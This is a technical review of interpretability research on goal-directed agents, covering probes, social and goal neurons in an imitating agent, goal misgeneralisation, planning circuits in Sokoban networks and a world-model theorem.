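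Stooke and colleagues take the rise in value as a sign that the agent understands it has found a solution. They are less certain why it throws objects. They suggest that it could be searching for a ramp hidden under them, or that it could just have a habit of moving things around when it does not know what to do.

The timing of the rise in the agent's value estimate supports the reading that it did not set out to build a ramp. The estimate reportedly rises once the agent can see the pyramid with something that looks like a ramp leading up to it. Ramps leading to goal objects were common in training, so the agent could produce a high estimate at that moment without understanding how the ramp came about. If it had been trying to build one, its estimate might have risen earlier, as the slab landed or as it reached for the gadget. The freezing is the hardest part to attribute to luck, but without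 knowing how often the agent freezes objects that are of no use to it, it is difficult to tell whether the freezing was deliberate or just something the agent does often.

### The three-cube puzzle

In the third case study, the agent is in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal is to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple cube but not near each other. "Near" means within a metre, so the solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The logic is easy, since the three predicates have only eight combinations of true and false, one of which is correct. The physical problem is harder, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange three cubes in a room gives that combination.

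The agent first brings the cubes together. At about ten seconds, when the yellow and black cubes are too close to each other, it looks at the cubes and starts to rearrange them. It keeps looking and rearranging for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it reaches a correct arrangement, looks it over and leaves the cubes alone.

When the agent cannot solve a task directly, it tries things and checks visually whether they worked, which Stooke and colleagues call experimentation. In the blog post announcing the agent, DeepMind (2021) described experimentation as a general behaviour useful across many tasks. DeepMind also acknowledged that intention is hard to establish and that such behaviours often look accidental, even though they occur consistently.

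The recording would also fit a simpler policy, in which the agent moves the objects named in the goal until the goal appears to be satisfied, then stops. This policy requires the agent to recognise success, but not to have any idea why an arrangement failed or what to try next. Forum readers disagreed about how impressive this would be. One considered recognising success much easier than planning ahead. Another replied that it is difficult for agents trained by reinforcement learning to pick the relevant objects, fall back on trial and error only when they have no better idea, and stop at the right moment.

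Such a policy could have come from the training process. DeepMind trained the first two generations with self reward-play, which alternately rewarded the agent for satisfying its goal and for undoing it. This taught the agent to keep changing the state of the world. Each later generation started by imitating the best agent of the previous one, but only at moments when it had not just received reward. The last three generations also trained on the ordinary reward, which favours leaving a satisfied goal alone. An agent trained this way could be expected to move things around while its goal is unmet and to stop once it is met. The same habit may explain the thrown objects in the ramp episode.

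The value estimates do not show whether the agent was experimenting or just shuffling the cubes. The researchers remark that, judging by its value estimate and internal activity, the agent was still "clearly not content" when it stopped moving them, so a high value estimate did not make it stop. The network may have been uncertain whether the cubes were close enough, or the decision to stop may have depended on something other than the value. An analyst could test for experimentation by checking whether the agent avoids arrangements that have already failed and whether its next move depends on which of the three conditions was broken.

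### Changing the goal mid-episode

Stooke and colleagues also tested goal pursuit on a larger scale, using 500 tasks from the test set. Each task had a single predicate as its goal, and they made the co-players stand still. Episodes ran for 1,350 steps, one and a half times the usual length. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps and a different one for the remaining 900, and only the second part counted. In training, the goal had never changed during an episode.

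For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent on the same games but wiped its memory when the goal changed, so that it started afresh on the new one. The agent scored almost exactly the same with and without the wipe.

This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour follows its current goal. If the first goal had continued to influence the agent, the agent that kept its memory would have done worse. However, the architecture makes such influence unlikely. The LSTM never receives the goal, so the old goal can affect its memory only through where the agent went and what it saw. The researchers suggest that this separation may be why the agent copes so easily.

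The equal scores are also slightly puzzling, because the agent that kept its memory had 450 steps to see the world before it received the second goal. If it remembered where things were, it should have had an advantage. Perhaps the tasks were easy enough that a head start made little difference, or the memories did not last. The benefit of exploring might also have been offset by a disadvantage, such as having to run for longer than any training episode. Scores at different times after the switch would help to distinguish these explanations, since knowing the layout should matter most in the first few seconds.

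The experiment covers only the simplest goals. Each goal had one predicate and the co-players did not move, so the agent never had to abandon a plan partway through or reconsider its choice.

### Tasks the agent failed

The agent earned reward at least once in every task in the main test set that a human could solve. The hand-authored tasks were less forgiving. In 6 of the 42, the agent never reached a rewarding state:

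| Task without reward | What the agent has to do | Related task with some reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that is visible but has no direct route to it | The same with a floor as the target |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object across a wide gap | A narrower gap |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor | The ramp in the case study |
| Make Follow Easy, Make Follow Hard | Lead a co-player to a particular floor | Keeping a co-player off the floors by tagging it |
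| Sheep Herder | Make a co-player stand near a set of objects | The same tagging task |

In the gap tasks, the agent has to build a ramp across a chasm, but it tends to fall in and cannot get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent assumes it cannot get trapped. The agent need not represent any such assumption to behave this way, because no training world contained a place it could not escape, so training never penalised it for jumping into one. Its way of pursuing goals worked in worlds where mistakes could be undone, and the experiment gives no sign that it foresees irreversible ones.

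The agent also fails when it needs several ramps to climb several floors. This would be expected if it makes ramps by throwing objects until something useful happens. If one throw in a hundred produces a ramp, and throws are independent, two in a row will succeed only once in ten thousand attempts. A frozen object also stays in place for only five seconds. An agent that understood what the first ramp was for could build the next one in the same way. Forum readers noticed that the results list Tool Use Climb 1 as a failure, even though the case study shows the agent climbing to a higher floor. One wondered whether this was a typo, and another guessed that the failed task needed more than one ramp, but the task's description is too brief to show which explanation is right.

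The agent also fails at Make Follow Easy, a task in which the co-player tries to stay near the agent and the agent's goal is to get the co-player onto a certain floor. The agent only has to walk there and wait. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want. Since the agent cannot see the co-player's goal, it would have to experiment to find out how the co-player reacts. It rearranges cubes when it is stuck, but it does not try out different ways of moving a co-player.

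The agent can achieve some goals that concern another player. For example, it scores in a game where it has to keep its opponent from touching any floor, which it can do by removing the opponent with its tagging gadget. It struggles when the co-player has to do something of its own accord. It may have had little practice at this in training, because DeepMind's task generator was designed to discard tasks in which the agent did no better than random actions, and getting a co-player onto a chosen floor is often impossible.

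After another 100 million training steps on Make Follow Easy, which took about 30 minutes, the agent consistently led its co-player to the right floor. The network could therefore learn the behaviour, but only through changes to its weights.

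## Neurons for goals and for other players in an imitating agent

The MEDAL-ADR agent cannot work out the hidden order in which it must visit the spheres in GoalCycle3D on its own, but after watching an expert it can repeat the route without help. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind's researchers looked for the basis of this ability in single units of the agent's LSTM and found "social neurons", whose activation indicates whether the expert is present, and a "goal neuron", which is active while the agent is inside a sphere.

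### Training the agent to follow and remember

At each step the network receives the laser scan and the reward from the previous step. The LSTM turns these into 512 numbers, which the researchers call the belief state. The belief state is the input to the policy, the value estimate, and a small network that predicts where the expert is relative to the agent.

The error in that prediction is the attention loss, which the researchers weighted ten times as heavily as the reinforcement learning loss. The attention loss is zero whenever the expert is absent, so it never directly trained the network to detect that the expert had gone.

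Expert dropout made the expert vanish or reappear at random, on average between 2 and 40 times per 1,800-step episode. An agent can't follow the expert while it is absent, so it earns more reward if it remembers the route.

Automatic domain randomisation controlled seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles and the expert's speed. It widened or narrowed their ranges according to how much the agent gained from the expert:

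gain = ½ × (A<sub>full</sub> − A<sub>solo</sub>) / E + ½ × (A<sub>half</sub> − A<sub>solo</sub>) / E

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout (full), never appears (solo) or leaves halfway (half). An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers perfectly gets about 1. An agent that scores just as well without the expert gets 0. The ranges widened when this measure rose above 0.85 and narrowed when it fell below 0.75.

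This procedure kept the agent dependent on the expert. An agent trained in a small, empty world without domain randomisation learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experimenting on its own, at which point its measured gain from the expert fell towards zero. The researchers wanted to study imitation, so they used domain randomisation to keep the tasks too hard for the agent to reach this last stage.

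### Finding the social neurons

To find neurons that track the expert, the researchers trained a probe:

1. They ran the trained agent for 200 episodes, varying the goal and the moment at which the expert left. At every step they recorded the belief state and whether the expert was present.
2. They trained a classifier on 70% of these records to predict the expert's presence, and kept 30% for testing. The classifier learns an attention weight for each of the 512 neurons, and a linear layer then turns the weighted activations into a prediction.
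3. They labelled every neuron with a weight above 0.05 a social neuron.

The weights add up to 1, so an equal share for each neuron would be about 0.002, and at most 19 neurons can pass the threshold. The neurons that passed held more than 90% of the total weight. In an example from DeepMind's summary of the work, a social neuron's activation averages about 0.00 while the expert is present and about 0.15 after it leaves.

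A classifier could do fairly well on this task by tracking time alone. If the expert leaves once, at a uniformly random moment in the episode, guessing "present" in the first half and "absent" in the second is right 75% of the time. In the published recordings, however, the activations change sharply when the expert leaves, which is evidence against this explanation.

The researchers ran the same analysis on three agents. The classifier was accurate for MEDAL-ADR and for MEDAL, which they trained without domain randomisation. It did poorly for MED, which also lacked the attention loss, and none of MED's neurons passed the threshold. They conclude that the attention loss is at least partly responsible for the social neurons.

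However, MED never learned the task: it scored zero and ignored the expert. An agent that follows an expert has to detect whether one is present, so social neurons might come from learning to follow, regardless of how the agent learned it. Running the probe on copies of MEDAL saved before and after it learned to follow would show whether the social neurons or the following came first.

### What the interventions altered

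The researchers then replaced some of the recorded activations with random numbers and gave the results to the classifier. They drew the numbers for each neuron from a normal distribution resembling its usual activations.

| Test | Social neurons | Other neurons | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Unchanged | Unchanged | Whether the classifier can detect the expert |
| First intervention | Random | Unchanged | Whether the classifier needs the social neurons |
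| Second intervention | Unchanged | Random | Whether the social neurons are enough for it |
| Control | Random | Random | How well it does by chance |

They report that in MEDAL and MEDAL-ADR, the social neurons contributed to the classifier's accuracy and could reliably predict the expert's presence on their own.

All four tests measured the classifier's accuracy after the agent had finished playing, so the changes could not affect the agent's behaviour. The 2022 paper nevertheless calls them "causal interventions", and a caption says the ten runs agree on how much the neurons affect "task performance". The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), changes the caption to say that the runs agree on which neurons "encode social information". This describes the experiment better, though the paper keeps the word "causal".

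Scrambling the social neurons was almost bound to reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers had selected the neurons it relied on most. Training a new classifier on the remaining neurons would have been more informative. If that classifier also worked, the network would hold the same information elsewhere, and changing the social neurons in a running agent might make little difference.

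The evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers' statement that the social neuron "encapsulates the notion of agency". "Avatar" is one of the object types in the agent's laser scan, so a neuron could track the expert by responding to that label and holding its value for a while when the expert passes behind an obstacle. Experiments with an avatar that never moves, or with a moving object that is not an avatar, could test whether the neuron responds to agency.

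The agent's success at imitation does not settle this either, since imitation may not require any idea of what others think or want. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) showed in reinforcement learning simulations that simple social learning can pass on knowledge of an environment even when the learner does not infer anyone's beliefs.

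### The goal neuron

The researchers found the goal neuron differently, by inspecting how much each neuron's activation varied over an episode. Neuron 123 stood out for its regular peaks. Its activation rises suddenly when the agent enters a sphere, stays high while the agent is inside, dips slightly just before the agent leaves and then drops to around zero.

The neuron fired inside spheres in all four situations tested: with a perfect expert throughout, with no expert, with an expert that left halfway, and with an expert that made mistakes. Its firing therefore does not depend on having an expert to follow. It does not depend on reward either, because the neuron also fired when the agent re-entered the sphere it had just left, which earns no reward.

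There is less evidence for the goal neuron than for the social neurons. The researchers give no score for how well it predicts that the agent is in a sphere, and each plot shows a single episode. They also did not log the data behind the plot in the 2023 paper.

The name may mislead, because "goal" is the GoalCycle3D term for a sphere. A neuron representing the agent's goal in the ordinary sense should be active while the agent travels to a sphere, and its activation should depend on which sphere comes next. Neuron 123 instead fires when the agent arrives, in one sphere after another. It therefore cannot store the order of the route by itself, and the agent must keep that information elsewhere.

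The neuron is also unlikely to represent a fixed location, since the spheres are in new places in every episode. The simplest explanation is that it responds to a sensory event. The agent's laser scan probably changes abruptly as it crosses the surface of a sphere, and a neuron that responded to this change would show the same peaks. The dip before leaving might reflect the agent getting close to the edge.

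The 2022 paper suggests, based on the height of the neuron's activation peaks, that the neuron anticipates reward and is related to "decisiveness and intention". When the agent was alone, the peaks were lower if it entered a wrong sphere or the same sphere twice, which the researchers interpret as a disappointed expectation. But the network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so a penalty could lower the activation directly, without any expectation. This explanation could not apply to the GOAT agent, which had no reward input.

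Penalties did not lower the peaks when the mistaken expert was present. A direct effect of the reward input could explain this only if the effect depended on the expert's presence. An analyst could separate these possibilities by feeding the network a false reward as it enters a sphere. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* omits the observations about peak height and the suggestion about intention.

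### Copying good and bad demonstrations

The agent's behaviour shows that it learns from the demonstrator. The researchers ran pairs of episodes in which the expert followed the same route in opposite directions, a method from a 1965 study of imitation in budgerigars. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction.

After the expert left, the agent kept scoring well for several more 900-step periods, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that it might have remembered either a path across the ground or the order of the spheres. Moving the spheres when the expert leaves, while keeping their order, would distinguish the two.

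The agent followed bad demonstrations just as closely. When a scripted player showed it a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent kept following that route and collecting penalties. The researchers were not surprised, because every expert in training had been close to perfect.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this agent as its main example of goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback in training was correct. The agent's reward depended only on visiting the spheres in the right order, but an agent that learned to follow the expert would also have earned it, because during training following the expert meant visiting the spheres in that order.

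To separate the two goals, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner and kept the partner present throughout. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a player acting at random. An agent that followed it into 20 spheres would get +1 for the first and −1 for each of the other 19, a total of −18, while an agent that stood still would score 0.

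With five spheres, an agent that watches only the demonstrator's movements cannot always tell a bad demonstration from a good one. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then every move in the route 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 is wrong, but the route still visits every sphere and returns to the start, as a correct demonstration of another order would. Only the penalties distinguish the two cases, and the agent receives them as an input.

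Shah and colleagues contrast this with flipping the agent's observations upside down. The agent then gets stuck in one place, which is a failure of competence. An agent that follows the anti-expert still steers around obstacles and keeps reaching spheres, which lowers its score more.

Their definition also requires the agent to have the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal, or to be able to acquire them with a little extra training. It is less certain that the MEDAL-ADR agent meets this requirement. Ideally, it would notice the penalties, abandon its partner and find the order by experimenting, but it cannot solve the task alone, and Shah and colleagues do not report whether brief retraining would teach it to. It could at least have limited its losses by staying out of the spheres, as agents trained without an expert learned to do.

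Both groups suggest training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns when to stop following. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training in CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which the coin is normally at the far end of each level. An agent trained on normal levels ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. Learning when to stop following might be harder for MEDAL-ADR, because to recognise a bad partner the agent must connect penalties with the route it is copying.

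### Whether the neurons could have predicted the failure

The social neurons are of little help in predicting the failure. An agent that copied only reliable partners would also need to detect whether a partner was present, so it could have the same neurons as an agent that copied any partner. To predict the failure, an analyst would need to know whether the network distinguishes good partners from bad ones, which the probe did not test.

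The goal neuron is a better clue. Its peaks were lower after penalties when the agent was alone, but not when the mistaken expert was present. This might mean that penalties affect the agent less when it has someone to follow, as its behaviour with the anti-expert suggests. But this evidence would be a weak basis for predicting the failure, because it comes from a few single episodes and the researchers did not connect the two. They discovered the failure by giving the agent a bad demonstration and watching what it did.

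Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone, so a system can meet the definition without representing any goal. Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "internally-represented goals" for learned models of reward and for less explicit representations that play a similar role. Neither neuron has been shown to play such a role in the MEDAL-ADR agent.

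A more useful probe would test whether the belief state records that the current partner's route has been earning penalties. If it does, the policy is failing to act on that information; otherwise, the LSTM is discarding it before the policy can use it. The agent would follow the anti-expert in either case, so only its activations could show which explanation is right.

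## Whether a representation that can be read out also drives behaviour

Neither the Kohonen maps of the GOAT agent nor the classifier used to identify the MEDAL-ADR agent's social neurons can show whether the agent's policy depends on the information detected. Researchers have since tested for such dependence in smaller networks, mostly agents that push boxes or navigate mazes. Their experiments indicate what evidence an analysis of an XLand agent would need.

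### Information that is present but unused

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Hidden unit A holds x + y, and hidden unit B holds x + y + z. The output copies unit B and gives unit A zero weight. A probe trained on unit A will recover x + y perfectly, but setting unit A to any other value would not change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a simple network with this property in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to argue that probes cannot measure what causes a network's behaviour.

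Trained networks can carry unused information too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step accesses. A probe may also compute something that the network never does. For example, if the activations contain the positions of the agent and a sphere, a powerful enough probe can calculate the distance between them.

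*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of probing, and reports that removing a feature that probes read well does not necessarily cause a large drop in performance. Elazar and colleagues measured the effect of such removal in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They removed a property from a language model's activations by repeatedly deleting the directions that a linear probe relied on, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that how well a probe reads a property does not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

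### Three further tests

One control is an untrained network with the same architecture, which Stooke and colleagues do not describe for their Kohonen maps. A network with random weights still passes on much of its input, and a recurrent one also retains traces of earlier inputs, so a probe may do fairly well on it. A much better score on the trained network shows that training made the information easier to read out, but the network might still not use it.

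Activation interventions directly test whether a network uses a representation. In Geiger and colleagues' version, the analyst runs the network on two inputs and transplants some activations from one run into the other. For example, in a network that adds three numbers, a certain group of units might store the sum of the first two. To test this, the analyst runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then puts the group's activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stays at 6, the network isn't using those units for the sum, and if it becomes 40, the transplant has probably broken something.

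*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes two problems with editing a representation to test whether it affects behaviour. The edit can be incomplete, meaning the network can still recover the information, which might explain why behaviour doesn't change. It can also be not selective, meaning it damages other properties that correlate with the target, and any change in behaviour might come from that damage instead. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size helps to rule out general damage as the cause.

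Analysts can also check whether the representation and the behaviour emerge together, by saving copies of the network during training, probing each one and measuring what it can do. If the behaviour appears long before the representation, the representation can't be necessary for it. If both appear at once, that is weaker evidence, since many things improve together during training.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

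In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, interventions and copies of the agent saved during training to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions.

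The agent uses the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) architecture, which has three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates each square's numbers using those of the squares around it. It runs through all three layers three times before each move. Earlier researchers suspected that DRC agents plan, because they solve more puzzles when they get extra time to compute before moving. But learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals.

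They reasoned that an agent that plans on a grid might store its plan square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- Agent Approach Direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square
- Box Push Direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square

Each concept has the values up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode ended. A probe that predicts these labels extracts information about the future that the observation does not directly contain.

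The researchers used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum for each of the five values. The smallest probe took the 32 numbers for a single square as input and had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a plan itself. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The correct value is "never" on most squares, so they scored the probes with a measure that counts all five values equally.

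The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw picture of the board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to their input helped a lot with the raw board but very little with the activations, which suggests that the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The raw board is a weaker control than an untrained network. A DRC network with random weights would already mix information from nearby squares into each position, which would give a probe more information than a single square of the board does. But the case for planning depends more on the interventions than on this comparison.

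The researchers read out whole plans by applying the probe to every square and drawing an arrow wherever it predicted a direction. The arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though some plans had flaws such as a missing arrow. The plans grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several routes developing at once. In some examples, a longer route that worked later replaced an obvious but blocked one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans became better predictions of what it later did.

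### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The probes also supplied the means of changing the plan. For each value of a concept, a linear probe has a list of 32 weights, which defines a direction in the activations. To make the network represent "the agent will enter this square from above", the researchers added the matching weights to the activations at that square:

new activations = old activations + probe weights for the chosen value

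The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that contains the boxes. The researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short path and a direction to the first square of the long path. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, they did the same for a box that the agent could push to its target by either route. They kept the "never" edits throughout, but stopped adding the direction once the agent had entered the square or pushed the box off it.

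An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, the researchers repeated the interventions with randomly initialised probes, scaled so that the edits were of similar size. The success rates, averaged over five probes, were:

| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random probe | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random probe |
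|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes may have succeeded as often as they did because the levels offer only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one can send the agent along the other. Their results in the Agent-Shortcut levels had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random edits must have worked much more often than others. The trained probes were still clearly better, and even their weakest result, for boxes in the first layer, beat random edits by about 25 points.

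The examples of edited plans are at least as persuasive as the success rates. The edit marked only the first square of the long route, but the probe then read out a plan that continued along the rest of it. An edit that merely pushed the agent in a certain direction would probably not have extended the plan this way.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 puzzles the agent solved when it had five extra steps to compute. The two measures rose together. This is more specific than showing that the representation improves as the agent gets better at the game, because it relates the representation to the benefit of extra computation, which a planner should gain.

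An agent counts as planning here if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. The probes and interventions provide good evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it comes mainly from selected examples in which it replaces a poor route with a better one.

### From probes to circuits

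Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network with 1.29 million parameters on puzzles that need long-term planning. They compared how well their probes could predict a property with how often editing the property changed what the agent did:

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Average effect of editing | Best-case effect |
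|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure for box directions counts an edit as effective if the researchers could get the box to move in at least one of the three other directions. The probe for the next box scored 74.2, but editing the activations it read changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 5.5% of cases. Based on probing alone, the next box would have looked about as important as the agent's direction and nearly as important as the direction of the boxes.

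The network may use these properties despite the low figures. The researchers edited only the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied, and they suggest that contradictory information on other squares may have counteracted the change.

The small effect of the agent's direction seems to conflict with the success rates of over 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved with a similar concept. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that the activations for the agent's movement affect its actions only when it is not pushing a box, which may explain the difference. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the edits were made while the agent was walking towards the boxes, when these activations do affect its actions. Those levels were also built to offer two workable routes, unlike the hard puzzles in the 2024 study.

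The researchers in the 2025 study inspected the network's channels directly, without using probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They identified 59 "path channels" that store future moves. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current observation. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. When they erased only 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, the share still fell by 41.3%.

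Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network's weights construct the plan:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short stretches of route next to them.
2. "Plan extension kernels", which are small grids of weights connecting the path channels, lengthen these stretches one square at a time.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
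4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers deleted the weights responsible for this suppression. After they made the plan extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 board. They found the extension and suppression mechanisms in four other networks they had trained independently.

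They conclude that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The results for the agent's movement fit this conclusion, since editing the path channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and editing with the probe in 20.7%. The conclusion is too strong for the boxes, where the success rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error.

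The two studies also provide evidence on whether the agent evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any value that the network assigned to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search by comparing complete plans. The 2025 study likens the strengths of the path activations to an internal value function because they determine which route wins. But these strengths do not reflect the penalty for each extra step. Short routes usually win because they connect to the target sooner.

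The Sokoban network was unusually well suited to this kind of work because its memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. The GOAT and MEDAL-ADR agents' LSTMs have no such layout, and what these agents see depends on where they are standing.

### Editing a goal location in a maze network

Researchers can find and edit a network's goal even if the network does not plan. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner, a case of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three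 distances in the maze, such as the distance to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. Replacing their activations with activations from another maze changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the two routes parted in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second condition is a control, because it involves the same kind of disruption without changing the location of the cheese. The changes in that condition show that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

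The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network. The agent often headed for the matching part of the maze, but it was hard to steer to some places, particularly those far from its usual path to the corner. Across all squares of a 13-by-13 maze, the average probability of taking each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These averages are geometric means, and they make the method look more reliable than it is, because at 0.695 per step the agent would have less than a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating.

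Moving the cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of the edits to the network's activations, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had missed. In a network like this, editing activations that represent the agent's goal can redirect the agent only partially.

### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues analysed a much larger network in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and wrote out its reasoning before choosing each move.

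The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with at most 39% for linear probes. The reconstructed maps were blurry. According to Arghal and colleagues' poster, the probe found the goal square in 87% of the largest grids, but it labelled about a dozen squares as the goal for every real one, and only 7% of those labels were correct.

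On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But an imprecise map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and more of the model's moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did. However, allowing more positions makes any move more likely to count as optimal, so interpreting this result would require a comparison with randomly chosen nearby positions.

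They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. For longer sequences, the decoder did better with the activations from before the reasoning, although it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line.

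The study included only preliminary interventions. The researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and patched them into the original run. This changed the model's choice of move only when they patched every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

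Patching every layer at the description of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it tells us little about whether the model uses an internal map. The information might be spread over many layers, or the probes might have decoded a copy that the model does not use. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

### A theorem about world models

Probes and interventions have to be repeated for every network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent of any architecture must have learned how its environment works if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

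By a world model, they mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For example, if the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. If this holds for every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, an analyst can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

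|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a perfect agent and a transition that happens half the time, the model's error is at most 0.1 at goal depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201, so the model has to become more accurate as the agent masters longer goals.

The method for extracting the model relies on goals that offer a choice. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door, and the true probability is 30%. The agent's goal is to do one of the following:

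- Move left first, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most *k* times.
- Move right first, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than *k* times.

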